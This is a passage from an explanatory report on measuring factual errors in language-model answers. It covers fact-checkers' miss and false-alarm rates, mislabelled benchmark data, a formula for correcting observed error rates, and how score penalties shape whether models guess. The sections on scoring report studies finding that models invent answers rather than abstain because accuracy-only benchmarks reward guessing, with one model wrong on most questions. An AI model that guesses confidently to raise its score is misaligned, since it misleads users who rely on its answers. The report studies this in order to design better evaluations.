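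The wrong numbers also tend to look plausible. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) compares people's mistakes with errors in two sets of model answers, one of which includes 375 wrong answers to questions about numbers. People sometimes drop a digit or confuse a unit, but the models almost never did, and most of their wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. The creators of the set with the 375 answers prompted a model to make errors, so natural errors may differ somewhat. Still, a checker who only asks whether a figure is roughly the right size will probably miss most of these errors.

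Failing to trace a number to its source is weak evidence that it is false. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number only when the surrounding words identify its source. Annotators traced 78 of the 85 certified claims to the right result, but they could also trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in another. An untraced figure should therefore stay labeled "not enough information".

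## How often human fact-checkers are wrong

Checkers with clear rules and enough time still pass some false claims and flag some true ones. After a first round of checking, Cecil and Freedman had other people look for errors the first group had missed, which showed how large the problem can get.

### What the first round missed

The study covers 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. For 140 of them, the researchers had told the chatbot to include an error. Twenty first-pass annotators (medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers) checked the answers in sections split at line breaks. About 2,160 sections contained claims. The annotators agreed poorly about which sections had errors, with an alpha of about 0.15.

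GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then proposed errors of its own. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to adjudication, for these reasons:

| Reason | Sections |
|---|---|
| The first-pass annotators disagreed with each other | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 reported an error | 389 |
| Nobody reported an error, although the chatbot had instructions to include one | 35 |
| The annotators reported an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

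At least one medical expert and one fact-checker reviewed each section. The experts relied on their own knowledge, while the fact-checkers had to look for a source. The experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596.

Cecil and Freedman then paired the annotators' first-pass judgements with the experts' judgements of the same sections. In 70% of the pairs, only the expert saw an error, and in 3%, only the annotator did. When they paired annotators with fact-checkers, the figures were 64% and 5%.

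Nearly all of the 834 sections were included because judgements differed, so the 70% is not a general miss rate. In 389 of them, no annotator had seen an error, so any error an expert confirmed there automatically counted as a miss.

A better estimate comes from a wider set of about 1,700 sections, which also includes those where the annotators and GPT-5 all agreed. A single annotator missed about 80% of the confirmed errors, catching 21% of those confirmed by medical experts and 20% of those confirmed by fact-checkers. When annotators marked an error, medical experts confirmed it 87% of the time and fact-checkers 75%.

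The 80% figure could be too low, because nobody rechecked the sections that everyone had passed. It could also be too high, because the adjudicators knew that earlier reviewers had noticed problems and read their comments before deciding. Medical experts reported an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the comments and in 85% afterwards. The rules also differed, since the first-pass guidelines didn't require annotators to verify the references in an answer, while medical experts could count a non-existent publication as a minor error.

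Even if half of the apparent misses were not errors, the annotators would still have missed about 65% of the real ones. The errors were not all trivial either, since medical experts called 35% of the sections seriously wrong on first reading.

### Adjudicators disagree too

Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81% of them. They marked errors so often that they would have agreed on about 80% by chance, so alpha was only 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, compared with about 62% expected by chance.

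Some of these disagreements are about what counts as evidence. One answer said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. The fact-checker found nothing to support this and marked it as an error, but the medical expert saw no problem with it.

Adjudicators can also give the same verdict for incompatible reasons, which an evaluator who records only verdicts would count as agreement. A chatbot wrote a section claiming, among other things, that people with cystic fibrosis need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. Both adjudicators marked the section as wrong. The fact-checker cited a hospital leaflet saying that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more calories than others. The medical expert thought that many children do need two to three times the usual amount, but objected to other parts of the section.

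Cecil and Freedman also rechecked part of MedExpert, a dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They chose 124 sections where GPT-5's labels differed from the published ones. In 65 of these, GPT-5 flagged an error that the original annotators had not marked, and medical experts confirmed 51 of these errors (78%). One confirmed error, about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis (a prenatal test), could have done harm. Another was about the use of stirrups during the test.

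In the other 59 sections, the original annotators had marked an error and GPT-5 had not. The experts rejected 27 of those errors. The original annotators therefore seem to have missed some errors and marked others wrongly, although Cecil and Freedman used a broader definition of error than the dataset's creators did and don't present their recheck as an audit.

### Why other studies report high agreement

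Many studies report much better agreement than this. In *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025), three linguistics students checked claims from chatbot conversations. In *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025), two people checked short answers to factual questions. The table compares these studies with three from earlier sections.

| Study | What the checkers worked with | Agreement |
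|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Separate claims, with Wikipedia as the only source | 88% to 96% |
| Lewis and colleagues | A draft list of claims and a supporting document | Alpha 0.83 |
| Niwa and colleagues | 50 claims, each with the passage that had decided its label | 94% |
| Dentan and colleagues | Answers averaging about 25 tokens and a Wikipedia page on the topic | Kappa 0.80 |
| Cecil and Freedman, first pass | Whole sections and no fixed source | Alpha 0.15 |

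In the first four rows, somebody had already done much of the work that causes disagreement. The checkers didn't have to notice a doubtful phrase in a paragraph of sound advice, choose a trustworthy website or decide when to stop searching. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) had its own researchers do all of this on ten examples, and they found high agreement hard to reach, especially when splitting claims and collecting evidence.

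The mix of labels matters too, and no single label dominated in Lewis and colleagues' study. They also calculated alpha only for claims that appeared on more than one student's list, so it doesn't reflect disagreements over what the claims were.

Removing difficult cases raises agreement further. Dentan and colleagues dropped every answer on which two language models had given different verdicts for any claim. Kappa between the human checkers was then 0.92, up from 0.80 on a different sample. They had already removed a "neutral" label because it caused most of the disagreements. These exclusions make the dataset tidier, but a team evaluating a model's ordinary answers can't leave out the ambiguous ones.

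High agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Lewis and colleagues' students agreed well with each other, but their verdicts differed from the original datasets' labels in 26% of the chatbot turns they checked. Checkers who receive the same incomplete evidence can also make the same mistake. In *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) gave annotators nine or ten news articles for each claim. These weren't enough to decide 13% of the claims, so somebody had to consult other articles.

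### Errors in published labels

Label audits show how many mistakes remain in datasets that researchers treat as correct. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each example has a statement, a document and a label for whether the document supports the statement. Language models flagged 344 labels as doubtful, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. They judged 159 examples ambiguous (9.1% of the total) and 117 mislabelled (6.7%, though the paper's introduction gives 6.6%).

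Both figures are minimums, because nobody reread the other 1,405 examples. Before the audit, Seo and colleagues had also filtered out statements too vague to verify. On the other hand, the reviewers saw the models' reasoning, which may have persuaded them in some borderline cases. The reviewers initially agreed on only 52% of the 344 examples and had to go back over many of them.

The verdict on an ambiguous example often depends on what the checker knows. In one example, it depends on whether "Red Devils" and "United" both refer to Manchester United. In others, the document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000.

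The counts before and after correction imply that the document did support most of the 117 mislabelled statements. The annotators of the medical answers, by contrast, mostly missed errors. A checker can overlook the relevant sentence in a long document and wrongly mark a statement as unsupported.

In *Are LLMs Better Than Reported?* (2024), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues found wrong labels in 6% to 21% of the examples they sampled from four datasets. In one case, the source text called Hillary Clinton the 2016 Democratic presidential nominee, but the label for "She is the nominee in 2016" was "inconsistent".

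Such mistakes can change how models rank. After Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, a small model designed for fact-checking fell from second to fifth place among nine models. A difference of a few points on a dataset with 7% wrong labels is therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another.

### Why checkers make mistakes

Experts often misjudge claims even in their own field. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD students checked research reports that AI systems had written on questions in the students' specialities. The researchers hid 143 test claims among the reports' own claims, including 120 that they had altered to make them false. Students had to pass this test to receive full payment. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, but marking every one as unsupported would have scored 84%.

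If any verdict other than "supported" counts as catching a false claim, the students must have missed between 28% and 47% of the altered claims. That range doesn't apply to ordinary work, where false claims are less common and may be easier or harder to spot. But the students were motivated specialists who had reported high confidence in their verdicts.

Huang and colleagues had already seen several causes of error in a pilot. Annotators concentrated well on the first few claims, then became less accurate as the session went on. They were also slower and less reliable on topics even slightly outside their speciality. For example, someone who worked on training language models struggled with a report about search-based systems, a topic in the same field. Adding a second annotator often didn't help, because one who knew the topic less well tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement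 but not accuracy.

Fact-checkers probably also miss errors because they rely on memory. In Cecil and Freedman's first pass of annotation, medical professionals caught only 12% of the errors that expert adjudicators later confirmed, while students caught 22% and AI researchers 37%. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each question, but the professionals did not. However, the groups checked different sections and were not randomly assigned, so the source requirement may explain only part of the difference.

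Unclear rules cause errors that checkers can't prevent by being careful. If one checker counts a missing warning as an error and another doesn't, they will disagree even if both understand the answer. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators often linked the sections they marked as wrong to comments about missing information or unclear writing, though neither problem necessarily makes a claim false.

### What checkers' errors do to the results

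Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false, and the checkers catch 60% of the false claims and wrongly flag 3% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, they flag 60 of the 100 false ones and 27 of the 900 true ones. The evaluator counts 87 errors and reports an error rate of 8.7%.

This is close to the truth only because the misses and false alarms partly cancel out. With the same checkers, other models would get these results:

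| Claims that are false | Claims the checkers flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% |
| 2% | 4.14% |
| 7% | 6.99% |
| 10% | 8.70% |
| 15% | 11.55% |
| 30% | 20.10% |

Fact-checkers' errors make very accurate models look worse than they are and inaccurate ones look better. They also shrink the measured difference between models. If 10% of one model's claims are false and 15% of another's are, the true difference is 5 points, but the reported rates differ by only 2.85 points.

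To correct for this, let *p* be the true share of false claims, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The checkers flag a share *c* of the false claims and a share *f* of the true ones, so the observed rate *o* is:

*o* = *cp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*c* − *f*)*p*

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

In the example, this is (0.087 − 0.03) / (0.60 − 0.03), or 0.10. By the same equation, each additional percentage point of false claims raises the observed rate by only *c* − *f*, or 0.57 points, so a true gap of 5 points appears as a gap of 5 × 0.57, or 2.85 points.

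*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Recent papers mostly use it to correct verdicts from language models, but the same algebra applies to human verdicts.

The correction can't recover the information lost to the errors. With perfect checkers, an evaluator would need about 680 claims from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 15% at the 5% significance level. With these checkers, the evaluator would need about 1,750. Both calculations assume independent claims, so a real evaluation would need more.

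### When the correction fails

The evaluator has to estimate *c* and *f* from claims whose truth is already known, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a calibration dataset. A small set gives imprecise estimates. Suppose the checkers catch 30 of 50 false claims and flag 3 of 100 true ones. The estimates are 60% and 3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 1.0% to 8.5%. Across that range, if the checkers flag 8.7% of a model's claims, the share that is actually false could be anywhere from almost zero to 13%. When most of a model's claims are true, the evaluator needs several hundred true claims to measure the false alarm rate well.

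The correction is also unreliable when checkers can barely tell true claims from false ones. The denominator, *c* − *f*, is then close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can become much wider. If the observed rate is below the false alarm rate, the formula gives a negative share of false claims. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic checker flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so the correction had no flags to work with.

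That study's catch rate was for patterns of errors, while its observed rate was for single conversation turns. Because these units differ, the corrected figure could only be a rough illustration. For the same reason, an evaluator can't use Cecil and Freedman's 21%, which is for sections, to correct a count of false claims.

The most serious problem for comparisons is that the formula assumes checkers' error rates are constant, a limitation that *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges when using it. Suppose 10% of model A's claims are false and checkers catch 60% of them. For model B, 15% are false, but it writes so confidently that checkers catch only 35%. If checkers also wrongly flag 3% of true claims for both models, the reported rates of false claims are 8.7% for A and 7.8% for B. Model B appears more accurate even though it is less so, and correcting both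 results with A's catch rate doesn't change the ranking. The evaluator needs to measure checkers' error rates separately on each model's answers.

### Reducing the errors

Training is a sensible first step because it takes little time. Lewis and colleagues gave their students a one-hour session with seven practice examples and a 15-minute video. Trainers should spend most of the training time on borderline cases, such as missing warnings, wrong citations and rounded numbers, and write down the decisions. Agreement between checkers during training is a poor measure of success because they can learn to make the same mistakes.

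Hidden claims with known answers are a better test. To make false claims, Huang and colleagues changed real sentences from the reports, so they only had to confirm that each change had introduced an error. For true claims, they used narrow statements that the cited source clearly supported. The hidden claims made up a quarter of the annotators' work, a large share, and four out of five were false. A set meant for the correction formula should contain many more true claims.

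The hidden errors should resemble the model's own, and someone needs to check them before use because a chatbot asked to insert an error may not have done so. Missing errors could explain some of the 35 sections in Cecil and Freedman's study where nobody reported the planned error.

A checker who catches 12 of 20 hidden errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%. That estimate is precise enough to identify someone who isn't reading the claims, but not to rank a team.

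Niwa and colleagues required checkers to record the passage that supports each verdict, which addresses errors checkers make when they rely on memory. The rule helps most when it also covers claims the checker passes, because otherwise passing a claim takes less work than flagging it.

How an evaluator combines several checkers' verdicts matters most when errors are easy to overlook. Suppose three people each catch 21% of errors, like the medical annotators, and their misses are unrelated. If two of them must agree before an error counts, they catch only 11%, fewer than one person would alone. If one person's flag is enough, they catch 51%, though in practice the gain would be smaller because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. Someone should then review any flag that only one checker raised, as with evidence that only one checker found.

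Reviewing a verdict with evidence seems to be easier than checking a claim from scratch. When the students in Huang and colleagues' study reviewed a model's verdicts and reasons, they corrected 32 of their own mistakes on the 143 test claims and adopted 4 new ones. They corrected none of the mistakes that the model had also made, which suggests that the new evidence helped them more than the second look did. After two more rounds with stronger models, their accuracy reached 90.9%.

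Adjudicators should give a first verdict before they see anyone else's reasons, and a final verdict afterwards. The claims they receive should include a random sample that nobody flagged, so they can't assume that every claim has a problem. This sample is the only part of the procedure that can reveal what everyone missed. If checkers pass 2,000 claims and adjudicators find 8 false ones in a random 200, about 80 of the 2,000 are probably false, with a 95% range of roughly 40 to 150.

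## Turning factual errors into score penalties

After checkers identify the false claims, the evaluator has to decide how much the errors should lower the score. This decision can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on which claims are false.

### One set of verdicts, five scores

The evidence supported four of the six claims in the invented answer about free buses in Norhaven (answer A). But its claim that free buses had reduced car traffic, which answered the question, was wrong, and so was its claim about why the mayor extended the scheme.

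Answer B, from another model, is right that free buses did not reduce traffic, that the town's traffic report attributes the fall in traffic to parking charges, and that the mayor extended the scheme. It gets the year, the size of the fall and the mayor's name wrong, so the evidence supports three of its six claims. Suppose raters who checked none of the claims gave each answer 8 out of 10.

| Design | Answer A | Answer B |
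|---|---|---|
| Share of claims supported, out of 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| 1 point off per error | 6 | 5 |
| 4 points off for a serious error, 1 for a minor one | 3 | 5 |
| Total capped at 3 after a serious error | 3 | 8 |
| Truthfulness ranked above helpfulness | Second | First |

If every error counts the same, A scores higher than B despite answering the question incorrectly. Weighting errors by severity puts B ahead, as long as a serious error takes off more points than two minor ones combined. A cap also puts B ahead, but if it is the only penalty, B keeps all 8 points despite three errors, and further errors don't lower the score of an answer that has already hit the cap. Applying the cap first and then subtracting points for the other errors fixes both problems, and gives A 2 points and B 5.

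Another drawback of the share of supported claims is that it leaves out the raters' score. A would get 6.7 even if it were barely readable.

### Truthfulness first

The ranking rule in the last row comes from OpenAI's instructions to the raters who compared InstructGPT outputs, published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). For most tasks, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. They could prefer a slightly less truthful output if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. If two outputs were about equally helpful but wrong in different ways, raters had to rank the one more likely to harm the user lower. A therefore ranks second, because a town council relying on it might pay for free buses without reducing traffic.

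These instructions applied to the final evaluations. When raters produced the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness first, so it trained and tested the model under different priorities. A ranking rule is quick to apply because nobody has to choose point values, but each rater has to decide individually what "slightly less truthful" means.

### Rubrics for research reports

Research reports make too many claims to be graded with a single verdict, so several recent benchmarks grade them against a rubric, a list of points that a good report should contain. The penalty for an error differs between rubrics.

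In ResearchRubrics, a benchmark from 2025, some rubric points have negative weights, for instance for misinformation. According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), the evaluator adds up the weights of all the points found in the report, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric might have three wanted points, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and a false claim weighted −4. A report with the first two points scores 80%. If it also contains the false claim, it scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 10, or 40%. A report with only the false claim scores −40%.

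A rubric item that deducts points for a specific falsehood catches only errors the rubric's writer foresaw. A general item, such as "contains misinformation", catches more errors, but someone has to check the whole report.

The grading instructions for *DRBench Pro* (2026) are more lenient. A report gets 1, 0.5 or 0 for each point, and a statement that contradicts the point gets 0, the same as leaving it out. A model that would otherwise get 0 for a point therefore loses nothing by guessing. If it could get 0.5 without guessing, a wrong guess would reduce that to 0, so guessing raises its expected score only if the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

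For *LifeSearch* (2026), experts weight each requirement by its importance to the user's request. This is similar to weighting errors by severity, but not the same. A report on a medicine can still be useful if it leaves out the dose, but a wrong dose could hurt someone. An evaluator who cares about harm therefore needs separate weights for omitting a point and getting it wrong.

A rubric can also miss errors in facts it does not list. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tested this by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible mistakes, then scoring both versions. The original scored higher 94% of the time under rubrics based on collected evidence and 87% of the time under rubrics based only on the question. In the remaining cases, the planted errors did not lower the score, and a single error would probably go unpenalized more often.

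A rubric may include an "accuracy" item but involve no fact-checking. One rule in *RubricAtlas* (2026) covers factual accuracy, but the model that applies it has no web access, so it can catch only errors that are visible in the text or contradict common knowledge.

*DeepResearchEval* (2026) instructs its graders to score a report's quality without judging its facts, which a separate system checks. Publishing two separate scores avoids having to choose a penalty and is a good default unless someone needs a single ranking or a single number to train on.

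### Why scoring without penalties rewards guessing

Where a single score is necessary, the size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines whether guessing improves the score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because most benchmarks reward it. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than "I don't know". Developers choose and tune their models by such scores, so they favour models that guess.

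Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6, while one that does not help the user gets 3 or 4. The scale in effect caps answers with errors at 6, but "I don't know" can still score lower than an invented answer.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later *Nature* version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 short factual questions to two older OpenAI models. The last two rows are calculated from their results.

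| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score per 100 questions, 1 point off per wrong answer | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Score per 100 questions, 3 points off per wrong answer | −46.4 | −209.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. It led because it guessed more often. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

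They also tested whether scoring by accuracy discourages developers from fixing the problem. Four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. When each wrong answer lost a point, the same change raised every model's score by 7 to 23 points per 100 questions.

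Replies to the paper mostly accept this argument but limit its scope. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that the argument is strongest for multiple-choice questions, where even a random pick is sometimes right. On open questions, a model gains by guessing only if it has some idea of the answer. The same paper notes that changing how a benchmark scores answers affects training directly only if developers also train on that benchmark. The change can still affect which models they release.

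### The penalty that makes guessing unprofitable

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *p* points. A model that has a probability *q* of being right will score on average:

*q* − *p*(1 − *q*)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if:

*q* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

An evaluator who wants models to answer only above a confidence threshold *t* can turn this around:

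*p* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3, and the *Nature* version prints 3.) A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from a company's documents, takes off 4 points because its threshold is 80%. A test prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) takes off 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

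Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain.

The same choice applies to each claim a model could add to a long answer, and severity weights set a different threshold for each kind of claim. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a minor error loses 1 and a serious error loses 9. The model should then include a claim with more than 50% confidence if an error would be minor, but only with more than 90% if an error would be serious. To show why one threshold does not suit every claim, Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing an acronym's meaning does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity, and that overstating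 the capacity is worse than making a small mistake in a study guide. They think penalties based on real harm are impractical because the harm depends on the application and the user. An evaluator who tests one product for one group of users can set penalties that better reflect that harm.

Factual precision also implies a threshold for adding claims, though evaluators rarely choose it deliberately. Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim's probability of being true is higher than the answer's current precision. Guessing therefore helps worse answers more. For example, adding a claim that is 50% likely to be true raises the expected precision of an answer at 40% but lowers that of an answer at 90%.

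### A current benchmark with a penalty

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that takes off a point for each wrong answer. It has 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and models answer without searching the web. The instructions say that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is:

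100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

When the benchmark came out, Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8. It got 36% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got 39% right but about 49% wrong, for a score of around −10. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that never answered would have placed fourth with a score of zero.

Those models are now old, but the benchmark is still in use. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the new version as part of the company's general ranking of models. Kalai and colleagues asked for roughly this, with penalties in the main rankings instead of in separate tests that developers can ignore.

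The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. A model that answers few questions correctly can therefore still get a very low rate by abstaining. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the best rate in June 2026, at 1%. One remedy is to compare the rate only among reasonably accurate models, as Voss (2026) does in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* with models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

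### Telling the model about the penalty

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. If the rule is hidden, a model's score depends partly on whether its tendency to guess happens to suit the penalty, since higher penalties favor more cautious models.

Stating the rule in the prompt helped the four stronger models somewhat. With a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 points per 100 questions and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they were still answering too often.

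Smaller models may not follow the rule at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on questions with short answers. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. The models were reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than to the threshold. Even when Moon told them how likely their answer was to be right, they barely used the threshold.

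Training on penalties has had mixed results. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate credit for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) argues that training with one fixed penalty teaches a model a single level of caution, which it can't adjust for users who need more or less. An earlier attempt to train a model on several stated thresholds failed to produce different behaviour for each, and the paper proposes a new training method to achieve this.

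Leaving the penalty rule out of the prompt makes sense for most human evaluations, because ordinary users do not state one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* does this to measure how products behave as sold. The evaluator should then publish the numbers of right, wrong and missing answers, so that readers with a different tolerance for errors can apply their own penalty.

### How missed errors weaken a penalty

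The threshold formula assumes that every wrong answer loses points. Suppose instead that checkers catch 60% of false answers and wrongly flag 3% of true ones, as in the previous section's example, and that the penalty is 3.

- A true answer earns 1 point 97% of the time and loses 3 points 3% of the time, for an average of 0.97 − 0.09, or 0.88.
- A false answer earns 1 point 40% of the time and loses 3 points 60% of the time, for an average of 0.40 − 1.80, or −1.40.

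Answering raises the expected score if 0.88*q* is greater than 1.40(1 − *q*), so *q* must be above 1.40 / 2.28, or 61%. The evaluator chose a penalty meant to require 75% confidence, but it rewards answers that are only 61% likely to be right.

With a catch rate *c* and a false alarm rate *f*, the general formula is:

threshold = (*c* − 1 / (1 + *p*)) / (*c* − *f*)

The table applies it to several catch rates, always with 3% false alarms.

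| Share of false answers caught | Threshold with a penalty of 3 | Penalty needed for a threshold of 75% | Average score of a true answer with that penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 3.0 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 61% | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 41% | 7.2 | 0.76 |
| 25% | 0% | 10.8 | 0.65 |

If annotators catch 25% of errors, a penalty of 3 no longer discourages any claim, because even one that is certain to be false breaks even on average. Annotators in Cecil and Freedman's study caught about 21% of errors. With a single annotator like them and a penalty of 3, a section with an error would earn an average of 0.16 points.

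A larger penalty can restore the threshold, but it also takes more points from true answers that are wrongly marked false. In the last row, true answers lose about a third of their value. A larger penalty also can't correct for differences in how often checkers catch each model's errors. In the earlier comparison, they caught 60% of the first model's false answers and 35% of the more confident model's. With a penalty of 3, the first model loses an average of 1.4 points per false answer and the more confident one only 0.4. Evaluators should therefore improve checking before they raise the penalty.

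Score caps are especially sensitive to false alarms, because one mistaken flag on a vital claim can ruin a good answer's score. A cap should apply only after a second checker has confirmed the error.

### Short and vague answers

Penalties can make it safest to write very little. If an evaluator deducts three points for each false claim and gives none for true ones, an answer with one true claim scores 0, while an answer with nine true claims and one false one scores −3. Giving a point for each true claim changes the scores to 1 and 6. But it also rewards padding, so the points should go only to claims on a list that the evaluator wrote before reading the answers. The evaluator can still deduct points for errors anywhere in the answer.

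Coverage measures for missing claims use the same remedy, as do existing rubrics with both positive and negative points. The training results in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* are some evidence that a balance is possible, but they come from questions with a single answer. It is less clear how well coverage credit works for long answers.

Vague claims need a different rule because they can be true. When a question asks for a date, "sometime in autumn" is much less likely to be wrong than "30 September". In AA-Omniscience, an answer that is accurate but not detailed enough counts as partially correct. It scores zero, the same as abstaining, instead of being penalized as an error. For example, "25" gets no credit when the question asks for one decimal place and the right answer is 24.8.

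Words such as "probably" are harder to score, since they can be an honest warning or a way to avoid blame. Kalai and colleagues leave this case for future work. One possible scheme gives a plain claim 1 point if true and −3 if false, and a hedged claim 0.5 if true and −0.5 if false. If the claim has probability *q* of being true, stating it plainly averages 4*q* − 3 points and hedging averages *q* − 0.5. A model does best by leaving the claim out below 50% confidence, hedging between 50% and 83%, and stating it plainly above that. Evaluators would need to agree on which words count as a hedge, and should test the scheme on a few answers before relying on it.

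### Claims that are hard to verify

A penalty for every claim that checkers can't support will punish some true ones. A separate verdict avoids this, but the evaluator still has to decide how many points it is worth, and the choice makes a large difference. In the dataset by Niwa and colleagues, 48.6% of claims were supported, 13.1% refuted and 29.2% left at "not enough information". With 1 point for a supported claim and −3 for a refuted one, the total per 100 claims is:

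| Treatment of "not enough information" | Total per 100 claims |
|---|---|
| Counts as true (1 point) | 38.5 |
| Counts as missing (0 points) | 9.3 |
| Counts as false (−3 points) | −78.3 |

Zero is the most defensible score for a claim that the checker could not confirm or refute, because it neither rewards a model for inventing an untraceable statistic nor penalizes it for a true fact that the checker failed to find. An untraceable quotation or reference should still count as an error. If the penalty is subtracted from a rater's overall score, zero may also be too generous, since the untraceable statistic could have raised that score. A small deduction would offset this.

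There seems to be no published test of whether a separate verdict makes the final scores fairer. Evaluators can at least calculate the scores under two treatments and report whether the ranking changes.

### One mistake counted several times

Suppose a biography gives a composer's birth year as 1940 instead of 1943. It then says that she was 20 at her first concert, 30 at her first prize and 60 when she retired, each three years too high. A checker will refute four claims, so with a penalty of 3 points per false claim, the biography loses 12 points for a single mistake. A biography that gives the wrong year but no ages loses only 3.

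The remedy is to group errors that depend on each other. The checker asks whether correcting the first error, and redoing any calculation based on it, would also correct the second. If so, the group receives one penalty. The dependent claims still earn 0 points, not 1, because they are false. If the errors in a group differ in severity, the worst one should set the penalty, since a minor error such as a wrong birth year may lead to a serious one such as a wrong pension amount.

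It is reasonable to group an error only with its repetitions and with calculations based on it, and to count new advice or a new conclusion separately. For example, an answer might say that a medicine is safe for children and then recommend a dose for a four-year-old. Correcting the first statement would remove the reason for the second, but the dose is a separate piece of dangerous advice, and a reader might act on it alone.

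There also seems to be no published evidence on grouping errors, and checkers may disagree about which errors belong together. If checkers record each error before grouping, the evaluator keeps the original counts and can compare the scores with and without grouping.

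## What checking costs and how to spend a fixed budget

Second checkers, hidden test claims and separate error rates for each model all improve an evaluation, but they take paid hours. An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between checking more claims and checking them better.

### What researchers have paid

Most published figures on time and pay come from studies already described, but two other studies used medical experts. In *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023) had experts compare a model's summaries with the trial abstracts. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five experts health claims from Reddit, each with ten trial abstracts to read.

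| Study | Year | Task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | 2023 | Biography with 26 to 41 claims, checked against Wikipedia | 10 to 16 minutes | $4 per answer, or 10 to 15 cents per claim |
| Liu and colleagues | 2023 | Search engine's answer, checked against the pages it cites | 4 minutes | $1.00 per answer with citations, $0.38 without |
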